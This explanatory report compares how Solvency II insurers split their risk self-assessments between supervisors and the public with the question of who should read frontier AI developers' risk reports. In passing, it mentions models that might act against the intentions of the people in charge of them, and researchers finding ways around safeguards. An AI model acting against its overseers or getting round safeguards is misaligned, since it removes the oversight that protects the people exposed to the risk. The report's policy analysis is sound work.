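# Should company risk self-assessments be confidential or public? Solvency II insurers and frontier AI developers

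## What is a risk self-assessment, and why does it matter who may read it?

A risk self-assessment is a company's written account of what could go badly wrong in its business, how much damage would follow, and whether its precautions are enough. Solvency II, the European Union's insurance rulebook, requires nearly every insurer in the EU to produce one, called the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA). The insurer sends the results to its supervisor, the public authority that oversees it, and does not have to show them to anyone else. It also publishes a separate yearly report on its finances and risks. Companies that train the most capable AI models now write assessments of the severe harm their models might do. Who should read those assessments is a newer question, and the insurers' arrangement is one place to look for an answer.

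### What an insurer promises, and how it can fail

An insurer takes money now and promises to pay later, if a house burns down or when a customer retires. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, IAIS (2022), describes this as a reversal of the usual production cycle. The insurer sets its price before it knows what the claims will cost, and it finds out later, sometimes not for decades. If it has charged too little, it can still look prosperous for years because premiums arrive before claims.

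The British insurer Equitable Life got into trouble this way. Between 1957 and 1988 it sold pension policies that guaranteed, at no extra charge, a minimum rate of retirement income, typically £10 a year for every £100 saved, whatever happened to interest rates. *Equitable Life U.K.* (Baranoff and O'Brien, 2016), a history for a think tank that insurers fund, describes what followed. From 1993 market rates fell below the guaranteed ones, and the company tried to limit the cost by cutting the final bonuses of customers who used the guarantee. On 20 July 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled this unlawful (The Equitable Life Inquiry, *Annuity Guarantees and the Hyman Case*). The ruling added £1.5 billion to the company's liabilities. In December 2000, twelve years after it had stopped offering the guarantee, Equitable Life closed to new customers. It never became formally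 insolvent, but many policyholders received less than its annual statements had led them to expect.

Outsiders had little chance of foreseeing this. According to Baranoff and O'Brien, neither the company's published accounts nor its returns to regulators showed the weakness. The company included no liability for the guarantees until 1998, when it entered a gross £1.6 billion. As a mutual, owned by its policyholders, it had no shareholders to watch it, and analysts paid it little attention. In 2008 the parliamentary ombudsman found that the regulators had failed to monitor and challenge the company as the rules of the time required.

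Insurers have continued to fail since then. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), an EU agency, keeps a database of insurers' failures and near misses. Its report *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2021) covers 219 cases in 31 countries between 1999 and 2020. Where an insurer reached resolution, the stage at which authorities take charge of a company that is no longer viable, policyholders lost something in 30% of cases. These figures don't give a current failure rate, because national supervisors chose which cases to report and most of the cases predate Solvency II. The causes supervisors reported most often were managers or staff who lacked the necessary skills, and poor governance and control. Both are hard to spot on a balance sheet and awkward for managers to admit in writing.

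An insurer can fail within months of reporting a capital shortfall. On 19 July 2024 the life insurer FWU Life Insurance Lux told its supervisor that it no longer met its capital requirements, according to *Echec du plan de rétablissement* (2025), a notice from Luxembourg's Commissariat aux Assurances that the company's recovery plan had failed. The company suspended collecting premiums on 23 January 2025, and a court ordered its liquidation eight days later, according to EIOPA's notice to policyholders (2025).

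Few customers can monitor an insurer for thirty years, so the state gives the job to a supervisor. The supervisor licenses insurers, collects figures and reports from them, reviews how they manage their risks, and steps in when they weaken. The European Union's Solvency II law, *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), makes protecting policyholders the main objective of supervision. Financial stability and fair markets are also objectives, but supervisors may not let them undermine that protection.

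### Measuring solvency

An insurer is solvent if it can meet its obligations. A supervisor needs to know how much the insurer could lose and still meet them. The insurer absorbs losses with its own funds, which are roughly the assets left after it has set aside enough to pay policyholders and other creditors. Solvency II sets two minimum levels for own funds.

The larger is the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), which is set to cover a loss expected once in 200 years. An insurer whose own funds equal its SCR should have a 99.5% probability of absorbing its losses over the next twelve months. Insurers calculate the SCR with a standard formula, or with their own model if the supervisor has approved it. EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* (2021), the agency's online text of the relevant article, lists the risks the calculation must cover, including claims that cost more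 than expected, falling markets, borrowers who default and failures in the insurer's own operations. This last category, operational risk, excludes risks from strategic decisions and damage to reputation.

The Minimum Capital Requirement (MCR) is the smaller of the two, and an insurer whose capital falls below it risks losing its licence. It must be between 25% and 45% of the SCR, under the article in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Minimum Capital Requirement*. The formula is designed to give only an 85% probability that this capital will cover one year's losses, so an insurer holding no more than the MCR could expect to exhaust it about one year in seven.

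Take an insurer with assets of €1,150 million and obligations of €1,000 million. Its own funds are 150. If its SCR is 100, its solvency ratio is 150 divided by 100, or 150%. Suppose that its MCR is 35, and that the requirements and obligations stay put while the company loses money:

| Situation | Own funds | SCR | Solvency ratio | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 150 | 100 | 150% | Above both requirements |
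| After a loss of 60 | 90 | 100 | 90% | Below the SCR; the insurer must restore its capital |
| After a loss of 120 | 30 | 100 | 30% | Below the MCR; its licence is at risk |
| No loss, but a capital add-on of 25 | 150 | 125 | 120% | Above both requirements |

A once-in-200-years loss, 100 in this example, would leave the company with 50 and still able to pay everyone. It can also pay everyone after the loss of 60. The SCR is set so far above the MCR to give the supervisor time to act before the company's capital falls from one to the other.

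In the last row, the ratio falls without any loss to the insurer because its supervisor has imposed a capital add-on, which is extra required capital that becomes part of the SCR. A supervisor may do this only in exceptional circumstances, which EIOPA's *Capital add-on* sets out. The main ones are that the standard formula or the insurer's own model fits its risks badly, or that its governance is too poor for it to identify, manage and report those risks properly. The supervisor must review the add-on at least once a year and remove it once the insurer has fixed the problem.

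An insurer with a ratio above 100% can still fail. If 200 insurers each held exactly their SCR and every calculation were correct, one would still use up its own funds in an average year. The calculations also depend on assumptions about each company's risks, and those assumptions may be wrong.

### The three pillars of Solvency II

BaFin's *Solvency II* (2016), an overview from Germany's financial supervisor, describes the regime's three pillars. Pillar I covers capital requirements. Pillar II covers governance, risk management and the supervisor's review, and includes the ORSA. Pillar III covers public disclosure and reporting to supervisors.

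For the ORSA, the article in EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment* requires an insurer to work out how much capital its particular risks and business plans call for, and to check that it will keep meeting the legal requirements. The insurer must also judge how far its risks depart from the assumptions behind its SCR. While the SCR covers the next twelve months, the ORSA must also cover the long term and risks to which the company could become exposed.

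An insurer that reports in its ORSA that the standard formula fits its risks badly gives its supervisor part of the justification for a capital add-on, although the ORSA does not itself set a capital requirement. A frank report can therefore cost a company money even when only one authority reads it.

Pillar III depends partly on market discipline, the pressure on a firm from customers, investors and analysts who act on published information. If an insurer's published figures are poor, customers can buy policies elsewhere and investors can ask for a higher return, so managers who expect this have a reason to keep the figures good. *The Standard Formula*, a guide by Chaplin, Charalambous and Machado from the law firm Skadden, treats public reporting as the core of the pillar. Equitable Life faced little of this pressure because it had no shareholders and its accounts did not show the problem.

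However, much of what insurers report under Pillar III never becomes public. The Dutch central bank and insurance supervisor, DNB (2023), explains that the narrative report to the supervisor has the same structure as the public one but includes information too detailed or confidential to publish. Insurers send the supervisor their ORSA results along with this report.

### What an AI developer assesses

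A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. People can use the same general-purpose model to write software, summarise medical research or run a long series of tasks on a computer, so its developer cannot list every use or misuse in advance.

An AI risk report is a frontier AI developer's written assessment of the severe risks its models pose and of its safeguards, whatever a law or the company calls it. It typically covers whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it might act against the intentions of the people in charge of it. The developer describes its tests and its protections, such as filters on dangerous requests and security around the model's files, and then argues for a conclusion about how much risk remains.

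Some of these assessments cover models that a developer uses only inside the company. California requires large frontier developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. Developers can submit these summaries confidentially through a portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

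A frontier developer has no capital ratio to sum up its condition. An insurer's losses and own funds are both measured in money, so anyone can divide one by the other. Insurers also have long records of claims from which they can estimate how often large losses occur. Nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes involving AI models, and a developer holds no reserve that could absorb one as own funds absorb a bad year of claims. Money might compensate some victims of a catastrophe such as an epidemic, but it would not reverse the harm.

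An AI risk report gives a verdict in words, such as "low risk", and the reasons for it. Without the reasons, the verdict is of little use to anyone who does not already trust the developer. The report is more like an insurer's ORSA than its solvency ratio, because the ORSA also contains judgments that no formula produces. Of the two, the ORSA is the one that insurers may keep from the public.

### The dilemma

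Suppose an actuary at an insurer doubts whether the company has set aside enough for future claims, or a researcher at an AI developer finds a way around a safeguard that usually works. Each has to decide how plainly to write this down. If only a supervisor or regulator will read the report, the company can expect hard questions and perhaps an order to fix the problem. If the report is public, customers may leave, competitors may quote it in sales pitches, and lawyers may use it in court years later. In the AI case, an attacker may also learn which safeguard to try first. A company may therefore be franker with one confidential reader than with the public, though this is a prediction about how companies behave and could be wrong.

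Even if the prediction is right, confidentiality prevents the people exposed to the risk from checking what the company wrote. They have to trust that the company reported honestly, and that the regulator understood the report and acted on it. Equitable Life's policyholders could rely on neither. But they had at least chosen the company, and with better information they could have moved their savings elsewhere. Many of the people an AI catastrophe would hurt may never have been the developer's customers, so they could not respond by taking their business elsewhere.

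A legislator can choose among three rules for who may read a risk self-assessment. The first is to keep the whole assessment confidential. The developer sends it to a regulator that must by law keep it secret, and the public learns about its contents only from what the regulator does or chooses to announce. The second is full publication, in which the developer releases the same report that the regulator receives, and customers, researchers, journalists and rivals can all examine it. The third is to publish some of the information and give the rest only to the regulator.

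Solvency II separates public from confidential information by using two documents, an annual report for the public and the ORSA for the supervisor. A law could instead use a single report, with specific passages removed, or redacted, before publication. Someone would then have to decide which passages to remove, and the developer knows the most about their contents but also has the most to gain from removing them.

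## Which reports does an insurer publish, and which go only to its supervisor?

Each year, an insurer publishes a Solvency and Financial Condition Report (SFCR) with some standard tables of figures. Its supervisor also receives the ORSA results, a confidential narrative called the Regular Supervisory Report (RSR), and a larger set of tables. This division follows advice that CEIOPS (2009), the committee of national insurance supervisors that preceded EIOPA, gave the European Commission before the Commission wrote the detailed rules.

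Parts of the system will change on 30 January 2027, when the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) starts to apply. The table gives the current rules, with the new deadlines in brackets.

| Report | How often | Deadline | Who approves it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORSA supervisory report | After every ORSA | Two weeks after the insurer finishes the ORSA | The board | The supervisor |
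| RSR | At least every three years | 14 weeks after the financial year ends (18 from 2027) | The board | The supervisor |
| Annual tables | Every year | 14 weeks after the financial year ends (16 from 2027) | The board | The supervisor; the public sees some of them |
| Quarterly tables | Every quarter | Five weeks after the quarter ends | The board or the insurer's top executives | The supervisor |
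| SFCR | Every year | 14 weeks after the financial year ends (18 from 2027) | The board | Anyone |

### The ORSA supervisory report

The detailed reporting rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015), which supplements the Solvency II directive. Article 306 requires the ORSA supervisory report to give the results of the insurer's assessment, in words and figures, and the insurer's conclusions. The insurer must explain its methods and main assumptions. It must state how much capital it believes it needs, and compare that amount with the legal requirements and with the own funds it holds. It must also describe how far the SCR calculation fails to reflect its measurable risks, and put a figure on any significant gap.

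The supervisor can therefore compare the insurer's own estimate of its capital needs with the official one. If the two differ, it can use the methods and assumptions to see why.

An insurer must send the report to its supervisor within two weeks of finishing the assessment. The original directive requires the assessment "regularly", and from 2027 the law will specify once a year for most insurers. An insurer must also carry out a new ORSA without delay whenever its risk profile changes significantly, for example because it has bought a competitor or started selling a new kind of policy, so a supervisor may receive more than one report in a year.

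### The Regular Supervisory Report

Articles 307 to 311 of the European Commission's regulation require the insurer to put information in the RSR that few companies would choose to publish. The insurer describes its strategy and competitive position, and compares its underwriting results (the profit or loss on the insurance itself) with its earlier projections. It summarises its internal auditors' main findings and what management did about them. It gives its board members' pay, a complete list of its assets and the results of its stress tests, which estimate how the company would fare in conditions such as a market crash. It also names any material risks that the SCR does not fully cover.

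Much of the RSR concerns the future. In it, an insurer must report any reasonably foreseeable risk that it will breach its SCR or MCR, and explain how it plans to avoid doing so. In the SFCR, it has to report a breach of the MCR, or a significant breach of the SCR, only after the breach has happened. A supervisor may therefore learn that an insurer is at risk of a breach months before the public does.

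EIOPA also issues guidelines on what supervisors should expect to find in these reports. The latest version, in the *Final Report on revised Guidelines on reporting and public disclosure* (2026), applies from 30 January 2027. For example, an insurer should use the RSR to report significant deficiencies in the data behind its technical provisions (the money it sets aside for policyholders) and any adjustments it made because of those deficiencies. It should also pass on recommendations for improving how it handles that data.

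The Commission requires insurers to submit a full regular supervisory report (RSR) at least every three years, and the supervisor may ask for one every year. In years without a full report, the insurer must still report any material changes and their causes. CEIOPS had suggested matching the frequency to the intensity of supervision, with a full report every year from insurers that needed a detailed annual review and at least every five years from the rest.

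### The quantitative templates

The quantitative reporting templates (QRTs) are standard tables that insurers across the EU fill in, so that supervisors can compare companies and add up their figures. The annual set includes the balance sheet, own funds and capital requirements. The quarterly set is narrower. Insurers must calculate the MCR every quarter, and CEIOPS argued that supervisors could not interpret it without some current figures on assets, obligations, premiums and claims.

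CEIOPS also proposed a list of individual investments. If a kind of asset ran into trouble, supervisors could then look up which insurers held it without first sending out a questionnaire. Insurers publish some of the annual tables with the SFCR, but CEIOPS envisaged that all the quarterly ones would go only to the supervisor.

Besides the scheduled reports, a supervisor can ask for an insurer's internal audit or actuarial reports, inspect contracts, question the insurer's outside auditors and require information after particular events, such as a serious failure of governance.

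### The public report and the missing ORSA results

The SFCR describes the insurer's business and results, its governance, its risks, how it values its assets and obligations, and its capital. The capital section includes the SCR and the MCR, so a reader can work out the solvency ratio. CEIOPS expected readers to include policyholders, investors, financial analysts, credit rating agencies and rival insurers, and advised that each report open with a short summary that policyholders could understand.

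The board must approve the SFCR before publication, but the supervisor does not sign it off in advance. In the scheme CEIOPS proposed, the supervisor checks the report after it appears, compares it with the confidential report, and can make the insurer publish a corrected version if the two do not match.

The SFCR has a section on the ORSA, but it covers the process and not the results, so a reader cannot tell whether last year's assessment found anything alarming. CEIOPS advised insurers to explain how the ORSA fits into their management and decisions, how often the board reviews and approves it, how they work out their own capital needs, and how they document the assessment and have it independently reviewed.

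An insurer may publish its ORSA results, because the directive allows companies to disclose more about their solvency than the law requires and the ORSA belongs to the insurer. Under CEIOPS's advice, an insurer may not publish confidential findings from its supervisor unless the supervisor agrees. The rules make an exception for capital add-ons, which the insurer must disclose with a short justification.

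### When an insurer leaves something out

A supervisor can permit an insurer to omit some information from the SFCR, for instance if publishing it would give competitors a significant and undue advantage. The insurer must say in the SFCR that it has left something out, and why. Article 304 of the European Commission's regulation requires it to put the missing information in the RSR, so the supervisor still receives it.

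An insurer must ask its supervisor before omitting information from its public report, so the supervisor learns of the information even if the next full RSR is two years away.

Article 304 applies only to information that the insurer has and would otherwise have had to publish. A risk that nobody at the company has noticed will be missing from both reports, and so will one that a manager has noticed and kept quiet about. To find these risks, the supervisor depends on its own inspections and on inconsistencies between the documents.

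### What the supervisor must keep secret

Article 64 of the Solvency II directive binds everyone who works or has worked for a supervisor to professional secrecy, along with the auditors and experts it employs. They may disclose confidential information about an insurer only in summary or aggregate form that doesn't identify the company. For example, a supervisor could publish the average capital need that life insurers in its country reported in their ORSAs, provided there were enough of them that nobody could work out any one insurer's figure.

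Article 64 makes an exception to this secrecy for cases under criminal law. If an insurer goes bankrupt or a court orders its winding-up, confidential information may also be disclosed in civil or commercial proceedings, as long as it does not concern third parties who tried to rescue the company. Managers who write an ORSA therefore cannot rule out that a policyholder's lawyer will read it after the company fails.

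"Confidential" in Solvency II means closed to the public, but other authorities may see some of the material. From 2027, where a separate body is responsible for the stability of the financial system as a whole, supervisors must give it any findings from insurers' ORSAs that bear on that stability. The European Parliament and Council also clarified that supervisors may exchange information with tax authorities in their own country where national law allows it, and may publish the results of official stress tests despite their duty of secrecy.

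### One risk, followed through the documents

Suppose a home insurer relies heavily on one reinsurer, a company that sells insurance to insurers. The home insurer has own funds of €150 million, an SCR of €100 million and an MCR of €35 million, like the company in the earlier example. A severe storm would lead to €150 million in claims. The insurer would pay the first €30 million itself, Reinsurer A would pay €100 million, and other reinsurers would pay the remaining €20 million.

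If Reinsurer A pays, the insurer's own funds fall to €120 million and it continues operating. If Reinsurer A collapses after the same storm and pays nothing, the insurer loses €130 million and has €20 million left, which is less than its MCR.

The insurer's risk managers work this out during the ORSA and finish on 10 September. The supervisor must receive their report by 24 September. It contains the storm scenario, the assumption that Reinsurer A pays nothing, and the managers' conclusion that the company should hold €125 million of capital until it has found more reinsurers. It also explains that they think the SCR of €100 million is too low because a storm bad enough to trigger the contract might also ruin Reinsurer A.

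The insurer's next RSR covers how it manages the same dependence. The insurer must describe its material concentrations of risk, any that it expects in the coming years, and how it will manage them. It must also describe the protection it is considering buying, so it would report a plan to bring in two more reinsurers next year. In the annual templates, the supervisor can look up each reinsurer by name and see how much it owes.

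The public sees less than the supervisor. Under the directive as it stands until January 2027, the SFCR must describe the insurer's concentrations of risk and how it reduces its risks. The company might write that it buys most of its storm protection from one highly rated reinsurer. The published balance sheet shows the amounts due from reinsurers but doesn't name them. A policyholder can also calculate that the solvency ratio is a comfortable 150% and read that the board reviews the ORSA every year.

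A diligent reader of the SFCR might discover that the insurer depends on one reinsurer. If the supervisor agreed that disclosing even this would help competitors unduly, the insurer would move that information to the RSR and note the omission in the SFCR. Either way, only the supervisor would see the scenario in which €20 million is left and the managers' view that €100 million is not enough.

### Why CEIOPS divided the reports this way

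CEIOPS regarded Solvency II as a "pro-disclosure regime" and counted on market discipline to help keep insurers sound. It also wanted the reports to share a common structure so that analysts and supervisors could compare insurers.

It made the opposite argument for the ORSA in a footnote. Supervisors felt that the results should stay private, to ensure that insurers "provide a fully transparent analysis". The footnote cites no evidence that insurers write more frankly for a supervisor than for the public, so it records only what supervisors believed at the time. Their view carries some weight because they would be reading the reports and knew how companies behaved towards them, but they also had an interest in continuing to receive the information.

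CEIOPS had more ordinary reasons for keeping other material confidential. Some was proprietary or commercially sensitive. For example, CEIOPS wanted the confidential report to cover how insurers choose their reinsurers and whether their reinsurance is adequate, details that a competitor could use. Other material concerned problems that the insurer and its supervisor were still discussing, or improvements the insurer had made at the supervisor's prompting.

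Forecasts also went into the confidential report. CEIOPS promised that supervisors would treat them as estimates, although an insurer would have to explain results that turned out very different. Investors might be less forgiving of a published forecast, which could lead a company to publish a cautious one or none at all.

CEIOPS also wanted to limit the extra work for insurers, who would have to write two narrative reports, so it gave both reports the same structure. The shared structure also makes it easier for a supervisor to notice when an insurer gives the public a more favourable account than it gives the authorities.

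So the public mostly receives figures that the law prescribes and descriptions of how the company operates, while the insurer's own judgements and expectations mostly go to the supervisor. This division was never complete, because the original directive also requires each insurer to publish an assessment of whether its governance is adequate for its risks and a description of how sensitive it is to each category of risk.

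### The new public report

From 2027 the SFCR will have two parts, which insurers must publish together. One is for policyholders and the other for market professionals such as analysts. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that these groups have different needs. The policyholders' part will briefly describe the insurer's business, performance, capital and risks, including sustainability risks. Technical matters, such as adjustments to the interest rates that insurers use to value their obligations, will appear only in the professionals' part, because they are unlikely to affect an average policyholder's decisions.

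The part for professionals will require less of the insurer's own judgement than the present SFCR does. The amended directive requires a description of the system of governance but no longer an assessment of its adequacy. Only insurers relevant to the stability of the EU's financial systems will have to publish information on their sensitivity to risk. The directive's list of contents no longer includes concentrations of risk, although every insurer that publishes this part in full must still describe its risk profile. The more detailed rules under the directive will determine how much the home insurer would have to say about Reinsurer A.

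The amended directive is stricter in one respect. Supervisors will no longer be able to let an insurer omit required information about its risk profile from the SFCR on grounds of competition or confidentiality. At present, the directive rules out such omissions only for information on capital management.

EIOPA's new guidelines still ask insurers to tell their supervisor more than they tell the public. Both the SFCR and the RSR will have a heading for risk-mitigation techniques, which include reinsurance. In the RSR, the home insurer should assess how well its reinsurance works and whether the reduction it claims in its SCR matches the risk it has actually passed on. For the SFCR, the guidelines add only some details under this heading about special purpose vehicles, which are separate companies that take on an insurer's risks.

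Insurers will report climate risk in the same way. An insurer with a material exposure to climate change will have to analyse at least two long-term scenarios in its ORSA, one with global warming below two degrees Celsius and one with significantly more. This analysis will go to the supervisor. In the public SFCR, insurers will have to indicate whether they have a material exposure and whether they have taken any action.

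### Audits, deadlines and small insurers

The new law also requires an audit of the balance sheet in the SFCR, except for small insurers and captives (insurers that a company owns to insure its own group). CEIOPS recommended external audits of some of the figures in 2009, and several countries already require them. Countries may extend the EU-wide requirement to other parts of the report. The auditor's separate report on the audit goes to the supervisor with the SFCR.

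An audited balance sheet gives readers more reason to trust the insurer's figures for its assets and obligations. If the auditor checks only the balance sheet, they have not tested the insurer's description of its risks. The audit requirement also doesn't cover the ORSA, which contains the most important judgements.

Insurers will have 18 weeks instead of 14 to publish the SFCR, to allow time for the audit. The first reports in the new form will cover 2027. An insurer whose financial year ends on 31 December will have until 5 May 2028 instead of 7 April, so the public will wait about a month longer for more reliable figures.

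The changes also aim to reduce paperwork. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025), now in force as Delegated Regulation 2026/269, trims the contents of both the SFCR and the RSR. A 2021 evaluation of Solvency II had concluded that the EU could meaningfully reduce its reporting and disclosure rules and spare insurers unjustified costs. EIOPA's *Final report on supervisory reporting and public disclosure requirements under Solvency II* (2026) proposes changes to the templates to support a wider Commission drive to cut reporting burdens by at least 25%. In its July guidelines, EIOPA cut the individual guidelines on the two reports from 39 to 22. It explained that the law was already clear enough without most of those it removed, and that it did not intend to lower its expectations.

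Small insurers with simple businesses will get the most relief. To qualify, a life insurer must have no more than €1 billion in technical provisions, and a non-life insurer must collect no more than €100 million in premiums a year. Both must also meet their SCR and stay within other limits, including limits on investment risk and business abroad. An insurer that calculates its SCR with its own model cannot qualify.

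A small insurer may limit the professionals' part of its SFCR to the required figures in two years out of three, but must publish the full report in the third. It may carry out an ORSA every two years instead of annually, unless its risk profile changes significantly, and its supervisor may let it wait up to five years between RSRs. These concessions reduce what the supervisor receives as well as what the public can read. The supervisor can withdraw them if it has serious concerns about the insurer, for instance if the insurer's governance is not working or the insurer is likely to breach its SCR within three months. But with fewer reports, the supervisor may take longer to notice such problems.

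## Who reads insurers' public solvency reports, and what use are they?

CEIOPS expected policyholders, investors, analysts, rating agencies and rival insurers to read the SFCR, but hardly anyone in Germany downloads it. *Does the SFCR serve its purpose?* (2024), a leaflet from the German insurers' association GDV, gives a monthly average of 33 downloads per company for the 2017 reports and 9 for the 2022 reports. Some companies recorded no downloads, and no insurer reported receiving an inquiry about the contents. Large insurers, including listed ones, averaged only 13 downloads a month.

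The later count covered 107 insurers from April 2023 to the end of February 2024, according to charts that GDV (2024) prepared for a press briefing. GDV also calculated that there was one download for every 264,000 insurance policies. Germans held about 473 million policies, so the ratio implies roughly 1,800 downloads. At nine downloads a month each, the 107 insurers would have passed that number within two months, so the ratio can't cover the whole survey period. It probably describes one month across the German market. If so, the yearly figure would be nearer one download for every 22,000 policies, which is still very few.

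GDV lobbies for shorter reports, so it has an interest in low download figures. GDV's *Überprüfung Solvency II* (2024), its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, calls for the EU to implement the revised rules without bureaucracy. In GDV's *Solvency II reporting requirements*, chief executive Jörg Asmussen dismisses EIOPA's proposals to simplify reporting as "merely a placebo" for many companies. The download figures also come from the insurers themselves. Even so, they would have to be hundreds of times too low before ordinary policyholders looked like regular readers.

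### Readers who do not show up in the count

A download count misses most professional use. *Analysing 2025 Solvency and Financial Condition Reports (SFCRs) of life insurers* (2026), by the actuarial consultancy Milliman, covers 652 companies in Europe and the UK. The reinsurer SCOR used the public data of 2,500 insurers in *Solvency & Reinsurance in Europe* to examine how much capital an insurer should hold and how reinsurance can help. InsuranceERM's *Insurance Risk Data jumps into action as SFCR deadline dawns* (2026) describes a data vendor starting work on the tenth annual set of reports. A vendor needs to download each report only once, however many clients then use the figures.

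Most of these readers work for insurers or sell something to them, which makes the readership narrower than CEIOPS had in mind. The reports can still be useful to the public, because an insurer has some reason to keep its figures respectable when it knows its rivals and reinsurers can see them.

It is less clear whether rating agencies use the reports. According to the Risk.net article *Solvency II a poor reflection of 'actual' capital*, Moody's, Fitch and S&P chose largely to ignore Solvency II ratios in their own assessments because they considered parts of the calculation uneconomic. They may still use other figures from the reports. They can also question insurers directly, and those that do have less need for a public document.

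### What EIOPA found in the reports

EIOPA reviewed the SFCR after three years of use and asked insurers, auditors, consumer groups and others for their views. Its *Consultation Paper on proposals for Solvency II 2020 Review* (2019) sets out the replies and the agency's own criticisms.

One of those criticisms, which EIOPA quoted in the consultation from a 2017 supervisory statement, was that readers could not compare insurers' descriptions of how sensitive their solvency was to shocks. If one insurer reports the effect of a 10% fall in share prices and another reports the effect of a 25% fall, readers cannot tell which is more fragile. EIOPA proposed a standard set of tests for all insurers, including a 25% fall in share prices, a move of half a percentage point in interest rates and a 10% increase in expenses. But EU legislators later narrowed the requirement, so fewer insurers will have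 to publish their sensitivities from 2027.

EIOPA also agreed with critics that the reports contained much duplication. Insurers often repeated what the law required of them instead of describing what they did. Some respondents complained that passages on governance seemed to be copied from company handbooks and barely changed from year to year. One respondent put the average length at over 100 pages and the overall cost at millions of euros. Another said that some insurers did not explain why their solvency had changed over the year, which is probably the first thing an investor would want to know.

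A consumer-side respondent reported finding many mistakes in the published tables and argued that a full audit would have prevented them. At the time, eight countries, including France, required no audit of any Solvency II figures. Several insurers replied that an audit would add cost but little benefit.

EIOPA thought insurers could fix part of the problem by following the existing rules, and it hoped market discipline would push them to do so. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because market discipline works only if people read the reports, and few people will read a hundred pages of generic text just to improve future reports.

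### The consumer groups' reviews

Consumer groups read the reports on behalf of policyholders. The German association of insured people, Bund der Versicherten (BdV), began in 2017 with the first reports from German life insurers, working with the analyst Carsten Zielke. BETTER FINANCE (2017), a European federation of investors and financial services users that includes BdV, shared BdV's concern that some of the reports were of low quality and not transparent enough. Insurers were hostile and objected that comparisons were meaningless because each company had a unique risk profile.

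In 2021 BETTER FINANCE and BdV extended the exercise to five countries. At the time, they were worried about life insurers that counted profits reserved for customers as the company's own funds. That autumn, BETTER FINANCE (2021) discussed the method with supervisors, insurers, actuaries and academics. A year later, BETTER FINANCE announced a second review in the press release *European insurers between solvency, inflation and rising interest rates* (2022).

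For that second review, BETTER FINANCE and its partners took the ten largest life insurers by premiums in each of Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands. They scored each company's 2021 report on eight indicators, such as its solvency ratio, its holdings of government bonds and its transparency, and colour-coded the scores green for good, yellow for acceptable and red for a problem. They used light grey for an unreasonably high solvency ratio, because they thought it might mean the company was keeping money that could have gone to its customers.

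The reviewers examined stricter versions of the published solvency ratios. Solvency II lets insurers raise the ratio with transitional measures, which end by 2032, and with permanent adjustments to the interest rates they use to value their obligations. In Germany and France, life insurers may also count surplus funds, which are profits they have not yet distributed to policyholders. The reviewers looked at the ratios without surplus funds. They also calculated what they called the pure ratio, which leaves out the transitional measures, the adjustments and any capital that shareholders had promised but not yet paid in.

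The ten German insurers had reported the highest average solvency ratio of the five countries, at 495%, but Spain had the highest pure ratio. Some German companies had a sufficient ratio only with surplus funds or adjustments. Overall, though, the reviewers saw almost no solvency problems and worried more that inflation would erode policyholders' savings.

They also made by hand the kind of comparison that EIOPA had wanted the rules to make possible. They picked one company in each country that had published how its solvency ratio would change if interest rates fell by half a percentage point. The ratio would fall by 53 percentage points at Zurich's German life insurer and by 3 at the Italian insurer Generali. An average saver is unlikely to find and compare these figures without help.

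The transparency scores deserve less weight, because they depend on the reviewers' judgment of, for example, how specific a summary is and how convincing the pay policy sounds. Spain and Germany scored highest, averaging about 11 points, and France scored lowest, with 7.6. Yet the same review lists transparency among the indicators on which French insurers perform best. Its account of individual reports is more useful. Allianz and ERGO had become less transparent than the year before. One large German insurer had moved more than 60% of its investments into a fund, after which it no longer had to report the details.

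The reviewers could not find some SFCRs through Google and found them on the companies' websites only with great difficulty. An Italian industry representative told them that most insurers in Italy had begun to send the reports out only on request. EIOPA had written in 2017 that the reports were generally easy to find on insurers' websites, so either they had become harder to find or the reviewers were unlucky. This weakens GDV's argument, because when an insurer makes its report hard to find, a low download count is weak evidence that people would not have wanted to read it.

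### Do share prices react?

Investors have money at stake and can act quickly, so share prices offer a better test of whether the reports contain anything useful. The usual method is an event study, in which researchers estimate a share's expected return from the movement of the whole market and subtract it from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return. For example, if an insurer's share price normally follows the market but falls by 2% on the day of publication while the market stays flat, the abnormal return is −2%. Researchers add up these returns over several days and average them over many companies.

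In *An Empirical Analysis of Market Reactions to the First Solvency and Financial Condition Reports*, Gatzert and Heidinger (2020) studied the reports that listed EU insurers published in English in 2017. Rohatsch (2024) gives details of their results in a German dissertation, *Marktdisziplin im Finanzsektor*. The sample was 48 insurers, whose shares rose slightly on average. Shares of insurers with particularly low solvency ratios lost 2.49% over five trading days, or about €25 million for a company worth €1 billion. Shares of insurers with particularly high ratios showed no significant reaction.

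The solvency ratio without transitional measures and adjustments, which is much like the pure ratio that the consumer groups later calculated, affected prices, but the ratio that insurers reported had no significant effect. This is good evidence that some investors were using the detail in the reports, because they had to work out the unadjusted figure from one of the published tables. Gatzert and Heidinger also used text mining to measure features of the writing, and found that these mattered less to investors than the key figures.

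Mukhtarov, Schoute and Wielhouwer (2022), in *The information content of the Solvency II ratio relative to earnings*, studied 571 announcements by 46 European insurers between 2012 and 2018 to see whether share prices responded to unexpected changes in the solvency ratio. Under the older rules, Solvency I, investors reacted to surprises in earnings but not in the solvency ratio. Under Solvency II they reacted to both, and some of their attention shifted from earnings to solvency.

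These results support the new solvency calculation more than they support the SFCR. As Rohatsch points out, Mukhtarov and colleagues mostly used press releases and turned to an SFCR only when no press release gave the ratio. A shareholder who reads the ratio in a press release in February may have little reason to open the full report in April.

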